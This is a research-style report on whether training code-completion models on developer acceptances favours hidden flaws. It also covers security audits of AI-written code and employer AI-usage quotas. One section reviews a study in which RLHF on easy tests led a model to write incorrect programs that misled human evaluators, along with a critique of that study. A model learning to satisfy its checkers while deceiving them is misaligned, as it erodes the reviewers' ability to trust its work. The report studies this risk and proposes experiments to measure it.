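*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, a controlled experiment from 2026, asked professionals and academics to judge security by choosing between fixes for vulnerable code and explaining their choices. Correctness, in the security sense, mattered most to which fix they chose. In their explanations, though, participants most often mentioned how easy the code was to understand, with security second. Professionals mentioned security much less than academics did. One possible reason is that they took it for granted, because all the patches had already passed an initial assessment. A developer who sees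 a completion usually has neither that assurance nor an instruction to think about security.

### Whether safer code loses acceptances

When developers check code hastily, training might not penalise its flaws. For training to favour flawed code, developers must also accept sound versions less often than flawed ones, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

Several programmers in *Grounded Copilot* disliked getting long suggestions mid-thought. One dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds, and another accepted a large block, then deleted everything but its first line. GitHub's concern about short, simple suggestions is consistent with this. If the safe version of a function needs ten extra lines to check its inputs, these habits would make programmers less likely to accept it.

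But in the industrial logs that Jiang and colleagues analysed, accepted and rejected suggestions didn't differ noticeably in length. Acceptance was somewhat higher among developers whose recent suggestions had been longer on average. In *Reading Between the Lines*, length also didn't explain why people put off checking some suggestions. The suggestions they checked first averaged 69 characters and the others 76, a difference that could easily be chance.

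These comparisons are inconclusive because long and short suggestions tend to appear in different places. A developer might welcome twenty lines in an empty file but not in the middle of a statement. Settling the question would require comparing a safe and an unsafe suggestion at the same cursor position, which none of these studies did.

Safe code can also be more attractive. One programmer in *Grounded Copilot* was shown a suggestion that checked that two chat users were different people, and said they probably wouldn't have thought of that on a first attempt. If developers recognise a useful check, acceptance training will favour it. The safe query's extra punctuation has no such visible advantage to someone who doesn't already know about SQL injection.

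The size of the effect also depends on how the reward is calculated. Cursor's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's length, so a longer, safer version might receive a higher reward than its acceptance rate implies.

### An experiment with easy tests

The closest experimental evidence concerns whole programs rather than completions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to satisfy human evaluators makes its mistakes harder for them to catch. The training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates people's ratings.

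The researchers started with a coding model of about 7 billion weights and a set of difficult programming problems. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train on, so they built a substitute based on how evaluators worked. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests that came with a problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Full correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the same verdicts, so the evaluators were judging something closer to whether a program passed two easy tests than whether it was correct.

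Ten students with Python experience then judged whether programs were correct, without knowing if each came from before or after training. The study covered 250 problems. The students had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

After training, the evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, but the share that were correct barely rose.

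| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so its result isn't simply due to a change in how many programs were correct. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

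Wen and colleagues also found that incorrect programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Compared with the original model's programs, they had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made them harder to understand by reading. They also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for, such as reading past the end of a list. For one problem, the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test, while the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried. On the full set of tests, however, the trained model's program passed only 26.8%, compared with 58.3% for the original's.

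The researchers also trained the model again, this time rewarding a program only if it passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of incorrect programs rose much less. This suggests that the easy tests, rather than reinforcement learning itself, were responsible for the earlier rise.

The result has limits. With ten evaluators, the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the model is small and old by current standards. The training on code also used an entirely automatic reward, with no human approval involved.

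In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection. Wen and colleagues had run a parallel experiment in which a model answered questions about long stories. Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model was never given the stories, and that the model in training received such short extracts that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Under those conditions, a model can learn to be persuasive but can hardly learn to answer correctly. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. Under the original conditions, accuracy had slipped as the reward increased. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they didn't measure whether the newer model's mistakes still misled people.

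Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the programming experiment, but they found that its software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In the LessWrong version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result. Training with the stricter reward probably ran under the same limits. If so, the limits alone can't explain why its programs misled people less.

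Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that real evaluators often can't check a long source either. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the experiment represents normal training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Acceptance is user feedback, so acceptance training is still a concern even though their objection weakens this experiment as evidence.

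The programming result probably applies only partly to completions. Pressing Tab is a weaker check than two easy tests, because the code doesn't have to run and developers decide in seconds, whereas the evaluators took nine minutes. But mistakes are easier to spot in a single line than in a whole program, and developers usually know their own projects better than students know a competition problem.

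### What works against hidden flaws

Most wrong code is easy to spot and reject, such as a completion that calls a missing function or repeats the previous line, so training on acceptance should make such mistakes rarer. Suppose that 20 of every 100 suggestions have an obvious fault and five have a hidden one. If training cuts the obvious faults to eight and raises the hidden ones to six, the total falls from 25 to 14, but the hidden share rises from 20% to about 43%. A company could then truthfully report that its model had become more accurate, even though its users would need to review the code more carefully.

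Many remaining errors appear as soon as someone compiles or runs the code. De Moor and colleagues describe how JetBrains hides completions that don't compile, so developers can't accept them. Other failures appear after the developer has pressed Tab, too late to change the reward for that suggestion, but they may change how she treats the next one. A programmer in *Grounded Copilot* said that each time Copilot used a plausible but wrong name, it reinforced the need to check everything. Developers learn this way only from failures they see. The unsafe query will crash when a visitor called O'Brien signs in, because the apostrophe ends the quoted name early. A developer who traces that crash may become suspicious of such queries, but she won't learn this from the query if no one with such a name signs in during testing.

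Developers also delete code that fails, and companies can measure how much accepted code survives. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports an A/B test with 29,000 users at Google that compared the standard Gemini model with a version fine-tuned for the company's own engineers. The fine-tuned model's acceptance rate for blocks of code was 4.49% higher, and the share of accepted code that survived into engineers' final submissions was 16.8% higher. Survival evidently captures differences that acceptance largely misses, but a vulnerability that nobody notices also survives.

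Companies can also combine acceptance with other objectives. The example suggests that a small correction would be enough, because the unsafe query leads by only 0.06. If an automatic check caught 30% of unsafe queries, a penalty of 0.20 for each one caught would cancel that lead on average. The grader that Microsoft used to train its unified Copilot model covers correctness as well as whether an edit is necessary and complete. The team suspected that a single grader with so many requirements would grade some of them less reliably, so it added graders for particular problems.

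That project also shows how much user metrics can miss. During internal testing, the team noticed that the model sometimes put correct code in the wrong place, such as adding a password field before the email field instead of after it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that neither the existing benchmarks nor the online experiments had captured this fault, although the experiments measured acceptances, dismissals and retained characters. Staff caught it because the company didn't rely on user metrics alone. The team then built a small benchmark of known failures, which grew to 19 cases, and used it to screen later models. A misplaced field is much easier to see than an injection flaw, so if a large A/B test can miss it, such a test can surely miss subtler faults.

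### An experiment that would isolate the effect

No published experiment appears to isolate how acceptance training affects the correctness or security of code. Jackson and colleagues report no test results or security findings for Cursor's retrained completion model. Wen and colleagues measured correctness but trained on a substitute for human judgement. Google and Microsoft compared models that differed in many ways besides their use of acceptance.

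A small study could first measure the missing acceptance rates. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) assembled 207 pairs of secure and vulnerable code and 660 pairs of correct and wrong code to test how well people and models choose between them. Researchers could adapt such pairs into completions, show each developer one version at random during ordinary-looking work, and record who accepts it. The results would replace the invented 40% and 34% with measured rates and show how many people notice the flaw before pressing Tab.

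Testing the effect of training would take a vendor with live users. It could make three copies of one completion model:

| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | reward for every accepted suggestion |
| Checked acceptance | the same reward, but only if the code also passes hidden tests and a security review |
| Control | none |

Each trained copy would need its own randomly chosen users, because the method depends on fresh reactions to the current model. Both copies should receive the same number of updates and follow the same display rules. All three models would then complete the same unfinished files, and reviewers would test the code without knowing which model wrote it.

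Each copy should have to write a suggestion for every file, even where it would normally show nothing. Otherwise the copy trained on acceptance might look more correct only because it had learned to show nothing in difficult places. A separate group of developers could look at each flawed suggestion for five seconds, to separate the flaws people spot quickly from those they miss. If the argument is right, acceptance training will reduce the flaws people spot quickly but leave the ones they miss unchanged or make them more common, and the copy with checked rewards will reduce both.

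The test would be small by a vendor's standards. Detecting a rise in vulnerable suggestions from 10% to 12%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it exists, takes about 3,800 suggestions from each copy of the model. A vendor could also run a rougher version without users by giving the same files to checkpoints saved before and after acceptance training, then testing the code they produce.

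## What security audits find in assistant-written code

Researchers and security companies have audited assistant-written code since 2021. Some give a model risky tasks and attack the results, some compare people working with and without an assistant, and others examine code already in public repositories. They all find insecure code, but at rates from about 2% to 100%, depending largely on the tasks and on what counts as secure.

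### Models given risky tasks

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had Copilot complete code in situations where a serious flaw was likely. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, according to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). The 40% figure doesn't apply to code in general. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) notes that another team's scanner flagged only about 2% of Copilot's output on a set of ordinary programming problems. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that a 2023 replication found insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%.

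Veracode, which sells security tools, repeats a similar test as new models appear, giving them 80 coding tasks without mentioning security. In 2025 the models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), published in July, puts the average security pass rate at 56%, almost unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the 11 new models, with 68%, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%.

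The flat average is weaker evidence of stagnation than it looks, because each round tests different models. Veracode also reports averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose ones. If every model belongs to one of those groups, the 56% must come from a different selection. Veracode contrasts the security results with syntax scores of nearly 100%, but code can compile and still not do what it is meant to do.

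Academic benchmarks now test function and security on the same program. One, *CWEval* (2025), gives a model the start of a function and a description that doesn't mention security, then runs the finished code on normal inputs and on an attack. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (October 2026), de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues reported results for 32 models from seven companies on CWEval's 119 tasks, with 100 attempts at each task. They measured the gap between how often the code works and how often it both works and withstands the attack.

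For OpenAI's main models, the gap shrank from 30 percentage points with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. All of that improvement came by August 2025, when GPT-5's gap was about 10 points. Google's gap barely changed, although its models improved a great deal. The table shows results for single attempts, and some figures are calculated from the reported gaps.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb 2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) |
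|---|---|---|
| Works | 69% | 94% |
| Works and withstands the attack | 38% | 66% |
| Works but fails the attack | 31% | 28% |
| Insecure share of working code | 45% | 30% |

Security improved about as fast as correctness on this benchmark, but it started so far behind that the gap remained. Working code from the newer model is less likely to contain a vulnerability, though the risk on these tasks is still about three in ten. Some of the improvement may come from memorisation, since the benchmark is older than most of the models.

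An earlier study using the same benchmark, by Cannavale and colleagues, concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer, and that Meta's open Llama models had made no significant progress. But De Moura and colleagues found that all five open model families they tested narrowed the gap. New versions can still do worse on particular flaws. For one task, earlier models searched for a piece of text directly, while the newest ones from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's input as a search pattern, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the computer.

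Coding agents do much worse on harder material. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, the researchers removed the vulnerable code and some of the code around it, ranging from the rest of the function to thousands of lines, and had agents rewrite it from a specification. Agents running on six leading models from 2026 wrote working code on 74% to 91% of tasks, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%.

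Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases, and each task centres on a place where a developer had previously made a mistake, so most everyday code should be safer than the code in this test. Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was both tested and used to help write the test, although it ranked near the middle.

They then repeated the test on four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

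| Model | Working and secure | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three of the models could evidently write safer code than they did by default, with almost no change in how often it worked. But even with the reminder, most tasks ended without a secure solution.

### A flaw that nearly every model writes

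Models have become fairly good at avoiding some well-known mistakes. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 83% for SQL injection, the flaw in the unsafe database query, but 12% for log injection. De Moura and colleagues found that nearly all working code for tasks prone to log injection was insecure, whichever company had trained the model.

A log is a file in which a program records what happens. This function adds a message to one:

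```python
def log_message(path, msg):
    timestamp = datetime.now().isoformat(timespec="seconds")
    with open(path, "a") as log:
        log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

If a visitor sends `hello`, the log gains one correct line. If the visitor sends `hello`, a line break, and then `[2026-12-05T09:00:00] Received: refund approved`, the log gains two entries, and the second looks exactly like one the program wrote. An attacker can use this to hide a break-in or create a record of something that never happened.

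The repair takes one line at the top of the function, which turns line breaks into visible characters:

```python
    msg = msg.replace("\r", "\\r").replace("\n", "\\n")
```

A developer who skims the original sees a sensible timestamp, a file opened correctly and the right variable in the right place. The flaw is a missing step, so it is easy to overlook. An ordinary test sends `hello`, checks that the file contains `Received: hello`, and passes. The forged entry doesn't crash anything either, so the developer may never have a reason to look at the function again.

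Agents that test their own work can miss flaws in the same way. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 207 lines of code and a test script, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and finished with 33 checks. The class passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the uploaded files with a loader that lets a file choose which Java objects to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the loader's safe version.

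### People working with an assistant

A developer can reject or repair a bad suggestion, so its flaws don't necessarily end up in her code. The results of two early experiments on this seem to conflict.

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and had 14 others work without one. The participants, mostly students, had two hours for short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, such as encrypting a string, adding a row to a database, and opening files only inside a permitted folder. On four of the five tasks the researchers analysed, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

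Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, with or without completions from an earlier Codex model. The assisted group produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the unassisted group, and the researchers concluded that the assistant added little risk.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Perry and colleagues saw only mixed effects on their own C task, so the two studies roughly agree about C. The shopping list task mainly required careful memory handling, where a mistake often crashes the program, and the students had basic tests to run. Weak encryption doesn't crash a program, and someone who hasn't learned which methods are weak can't spot the problem by running the code. Perry's participants also had far less time and used a different model, which they queried in a separate window, copying the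 answers into their code.

Both studies were small, and a comparison group of 14 leaves a lot of room for chance. Sandoval and colleagues traced 63% of the assisted group's bugs to code the students wrote themselves and 36% to suggestions they accepted. This doesn't show that the students wrote worse code than the assistant, because they may also have written most of the program.

Newer trials find little overall effect on security. Jost and colleagues hired 159 freelance developers to build the login and link-management parts of a website in Python. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third the paid version. Among the 138 working solutions, the average security score out of 5 was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.077), whereas developers with more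 programming experience did score significantly higher. The share of solutions with each flaw was:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Missing input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another website can act in a logged-in user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

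Gemini seems to have helped most where the fix is a standard function call, such as a password-hashing routine. Veracode's results follow a similar pattern, with high scores for cryptography and SQL injection but only 15% for cross-site scripting.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues had 44 professional developers write two pieces of Java, one with Copilot and one without. The harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Of the 22 developers who tried this without Copilot, 10 got it working, compared with 20 of the 22 who used Copilot. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure. The standard was strict, and several protections were missing from every program, so the trial had little chance of showing whether Copilot made security better or worse.

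An assistant can increase the amount of insecure code without making any one program less secure. Copilot doubled the number of working Gmail programs, all of which were flawed, and a working program is much more likely to reach users than one that doesn't run.

The developers knew that the researchers would check security, but only two of the 44 deliberately raised it with Copilot. When the researchers later reopened the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard. It didn't mention several of the missing protections in the Gmail task.

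### Code in public repositories

Trials use invented tasks, and developers may take more care with their own projects, so Fu and colleagues scanned Python and JavaScript snippets on GitHub that developers had written with Copilot and two other assistants. According to Mousavi and colleagues, the scan found security weaknesses of 43 types in about 30% of the snippets. Such a scan can cover only code labelled as an assistant's, which may not be typical, and the figure needs a comparison with similar code that people wrote alone. In a separate test, Asare and colleagues gave Copilot the beginning of code in which human developers had introduced a vulnerability, and Copilot repeated it about a third of the time.

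Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub between late 2024 and September 2025. They found 1,293 related to security, such as those that fixed a vulnerability or added a login check. Reviewers merged 61.5% of the security-related pull requests that were no longer open, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests and 79.2% of security-related ones by humans in the same repositories.

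Size explains most of the gap in merge rates between agents' security-related pull requests and their other pull requests, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers distrust agents on security in particular. Siddiq and colleagues sorted the agents' requests by description length. Reviewers merged about 85% of those with short and medium descriptions, whether or not they concerned security. Among those with long descriptions, reviewers merged 53.4% of the security-related requests and 60.2% of the rest. The comparison with human authors doesn't adjust for size.

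The study measured merging and didn't test the code for vulnerabilities. Its most worrying finding is that half of the pull requests that weren't about security were closed within about seven minutes. OpenAI's Codex opened most of these, and a single repository accounts for more than a quarter of the whole dataset, so the figure doesn't reflect how a typical project treats an agent's work. But an unsafe file loader or code that lets attackers forge log entries is most likely to arrive in a pull request like these, because the stated purpose is a new feature and the reviewer has no reason to think about attackers.

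### Whether acceptance training is to blame

The audits show that models write insecure code and that people keep it. Training on acceptances may not have caused the flaws, because the public code that models learn from contains the same ones. Sandoval and colleagues give the example of MD5, a broken method of protecting passwords that models learn to suggest because it still appears in old repositories.

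Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence of this. Their security experts examined 120 failed attempts and saw that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers had removed that code from the project, so it almost certainly came from training data.

The code around the cursor also affects security. In one CWEval task, the Python file already imports an unsafe loader for settings files, and most models use it. About 80% of the working Python solutions to such tasks were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default.

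Log injection is especially hard to attribute to acceptance feedback. Models from seven companies leave out the same step, and it's unlikely that training on developers' reactions produced the same omission in all of them. A shared cause is more plausible, such as public code that rarely includes the step, or training that rewards code for passing functional tests. Wu and colleagues suspect that this kind of reward contributes to the wider problem.

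Acceptance training could still keep a flaw common, or make it more common, after a model has learned it from public code. The results with a security reminder suggest this is possible, since the same model can write safe or unsafe code and training influences which it writes by default.

The benchmarks are also poorly suited to detecting the effect, because they didn't test the models known to have been trained on users' reactions. Veracode tested models outside any coding product, and Wu and colleagues ran theirs in Claude Code and Codex. Neither tested Cursor's Tab or Composer. De Moura and colleagues, however, tested Kimi K2.5, the open model from which Cursor built Composer 2. Running the same 119 tasks on Composer 2 would show whether Cursor's training as a whole made its code more or less secure, but not how much of the change came from users' reactions.

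## Employer mandates and usage quotas

Training on acceptances makes sense only if developers accept suggestions because they want the code. In 2025 and 2026, several large employers gave developers another reason to accept them by setting targets for AI use, ranking staff by how much they used it, or including usage in performance reviews. Some developers responded by using the tools just to raise their numbers.

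### Targets, reviews and leaderboards

Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, set different goals for different groups of engineers, according to internal documents obtained by Business Insider. The Week (2026), Republic World's *After 700 Layoffs at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg Now Sets Bizarre Targets* and Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* summarise them:

| Group at Meta | Target | Due |
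|---|---|---|
| Core product teams | about 55% of code changes made with AI assistance; 80% of mid- to senior-level engineers using AI tools | late 2025 |
| Scalable Machine Learning | 50% to 80% of code AI-assisted | February 2026 |
| Creation | 65% of engineers writing more than 75% of their committed code with AI | first half of 2026 |

Employers don't always track whether usage targets are met. A senior engineering manager said of the Scalable Machine Learning goal, "We are not tracking this via metrics."

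In November 2025 Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, told staff that their performance reviews would assess "AI-driven impact" from 2026 (HR Grapevine, *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026*, 2025). The policy was fully active by February (eWeek, *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*, 2026). In principle, an employee could do well under it with a few good uses of AI. But one Meta employee built a leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers purely by the tokens they consumed. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) gives a total of more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker.

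Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. A group of employees created KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored staff on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI developer platform. Managers had already been pushing engineers towards AI less directly. In 2025, Amazon engineers described higher expectations and shorter deadlines, and one said a website feature that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready within days (New York Times, quoted in TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*). Such deadlines can make developers less careful about what they accept, even if nobody tracks their token use.

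OpenAI has a usage leaderboard, and its heaviest user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft reportedly used leaderboards as well. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, told staff that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation".

### Why employers pushed

Gale's stated reason was that Meta wanted "to recognize people who are helping us get there faster", where "there" meant an "AI-native future". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. One engineer, whom Bosworth already considered his best, is a poor guide to what the same spending would do for the others.

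Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. He didn't explain why he set the threshold at half the engineer's salary. Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens, and Roytburg points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are also heavily invested in the technology they were urging their staff to use.

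Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. A developer may well be slower in her first weeks with an agent than she was before, so an employer that expects a later gain has a reason to push her through them. But use itself is the easiest thing to reward, and Luria also warned, "You get the behavior that you create the incentive for."

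### Using tools only to be counted

Developers soon called this behavior "tokenmaxxing", or consuming as many tokens as possible whether or not the work needs them. Amazon employees gave AI agents pointless tasks to climb KiroRank. Some used MeshClaw, an internal system for building agents that handle coding, email and other routine work, according to TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*.

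Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times they worried managers were watching, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Others admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated on the leaderboard, including one who did so after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

These accounts come from a few unnamed employees and don't show how common the practice was. They do suggest that even an unofficial ranking can put pressure on people.

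### From leaderboards to spending caps

The reversal began in spring 2026, mostly because of cost. Meta's leaderboard came down in April, after the news site The Information reported on it. Amazon shut down its KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon told employees internally that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use the tools. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that Amazon had actually shut it down because of cheating and expense.

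Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code by April. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the company had found no clear relationship between higher AI spending and successful products. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) notes that the overrun itself doesn't show that the money was wasted, because Uber's engineers had taken up the tool faster than the company expected.

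In June Meta told about 6,000 employees that it would track their AI spending in real time, set budgets and limit their tokens, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). AT&T began to restrict some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Walmart among the companies capping use. In May Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licences in its experiences and devices division, citing cost, and moved the engineers to Copilot's command-line tool. It had added token limits by August, according to *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026).

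Atlassian, an Australian software company, gave its research and development staff monthly "AI wallets" of $500 to $2,000. Employees lose access when the money runs out, though they can ask for more. A spokesperson said the wallets raised the amount employees could spend, according to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* (2026).

Caps remove the reason to run an agent without a useful task, but they could distort feedback in the opposite direction. A developer near the end of her budget may keep a mediocre answer because asking for a better one costs money.

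### Amazon's October guidance

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers and a revised description of their role. According to *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), Amazon would rather measure long-term outcomes, but these arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. Some parts of the company had therefore used token counts, adoption of AI tools, and numbers of code changes and reviews. The memo calls these metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex. Under the memo, engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document why, and Amazon would treat that as informative rather than as a failure.

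Amazon kept the metrics, though. Its engineering leaders wrote in a memo that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and that engineers could use them with care when thinking about their careers. Tilo (2026) notes in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the memo leaves open whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions.

Even if the correlation is real, it doesn't show that more AI use causes better results, because strong teams might adopt new tools first. If "outputs" include the number of code changes, a tool that writes more code will also raise them almost automatically. The randomised Copilot trials at Microsoft and Accenture avoided the first problem but not the second.

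The memo advises managers to look at teams in the 10th percentile of AI adoption to find out why they aren't using AI effectively, and at teams in the 90th to check whether heavy use is producing matching gains. Checking the heaviest users is a sensible guard against tokenmaxxing. But questioning the lightest users may preserve some of the old pressure, because there is always a bottom tenth, and engineers can avoid being questioned by using the tools a little more.

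Amazon has also kept its 80% weekly target and adopted a measure called "normalised deployments". Tilo says it tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, while the Miami Herald says it counts AI-assisted code that ships. A pointless agent run would no longer raise the score, but a developer could still raise it by having an assistant write code she could have typed just as quickly herself.

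### What a quota does to acceptance data

Suppose developers normally accept 50% of good suggestions and 10% of bad ones. Their employer then sets a target for the share of code written with AI, and they make 30% of their decisions only to meet it. In those decisions they accept 90% of whatever appears. All of these figures are invented. The new acceptance rates are

good: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 90% = 62%

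bad: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%.

Under Cursor's simplified reward, with its threshold of 25%, the average rewards change as follows:

| Suggestion | Accepted, no quota | Reward, no quota | Accepted, with quota | Reward, with quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0.25 | 62% | 0.37 |
| Bad | 10% | −0.15 | 34% | 0.09 |

Showing a bad suggestion now scores higher than showing nothing. With these figures, that happens once quota decisions exceed about 19% of the total.

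Good suggestions still get a higher reward than bad ones, so training favors the good one wherever the model can write either. This differs from the example of the unsafe database query, where the worse version had the higher reward. The quota does harm where the model can't write a good suggestion, because the model learns to show a bad one where it would previously have learned to show nothing.

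The quota also makes the two kinds harder to tell apart, because the gap between their acceptance rates shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28 and individual decisions become noisier. A company would need about 2.8 times as many decisions to measure the gap with the same relative precision.

A company that uses acceptances to filter training examples would have a different problem. Suppose the assistant shows 1,000 suggestions, of which 600 are good:

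| | No quota | With quota |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions accepted | 300 | 372 |
| Bad suggestions accepted | 40 | 136 |
| Acceptance rate | 34% | 51% |
| Bad share of accepted suggestions | 12% | 27% |

The acceptance rate rises by half although the model hasn't changed, and the share of bad examples in the filtered data more than doubles.

The vendor could correct for this by raising the reward threshold from 25% to 44.5%, so that showing bad suggestions would again have a negative expected reward and showing good ones would still have a positive one. But to do so, it would have to know how many decisions developers made to meet the quota. If it applied the higher threshold to everyone, the model would also learn to withhold suggestions that developers without a quota accept 40% of the time.

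The example assumes that developers under a quota barely look at what they accept. They could instead meet the target by accepting easy, harmless suggestions, such as a loop they had already planned to write. In that case the acceptance rate would rise with much less damage to the training data.

### Which quotas could reach a model

Most of the targets reported in 2025 and 2026 were not acceptance targets, and the cheapest way to meet each one would leave different traces:

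| Target | Cheapest way to meet it | Feedback it might distort |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly use | one request a week | almost none |
| Tokens consumed | give an agent a long, pointless task | agent sessions |
| Share of committed code written with AI | accept suggestions and keep them | acceptance and retention |
| AI-assisted code that ships | have an assistant write routine changes | merges |

A token target gives a developer no reason to accept a code completion, because the model has already generated it. The target could still affect the data from agents. Suppose she tells an agent to reorganise a folder of old scripts and never opens the result. The edits persist because nobody returns to them, and she doesn't complain. A company that judges agents by whether edits persist and whether users send dissatisfied replies, as Cursor does, might count the session as a success.

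Targets for committed code, like those at Meta, are more worrying for completion models because they distort retention data as well as acceptance rates. A developer who accepts a suggestion only to raise her acceptance rate can delete it a moment later, and a retention check would catch that. If her employer counts committed code, she has to leave the suggestion in the file, so the check would miss it.

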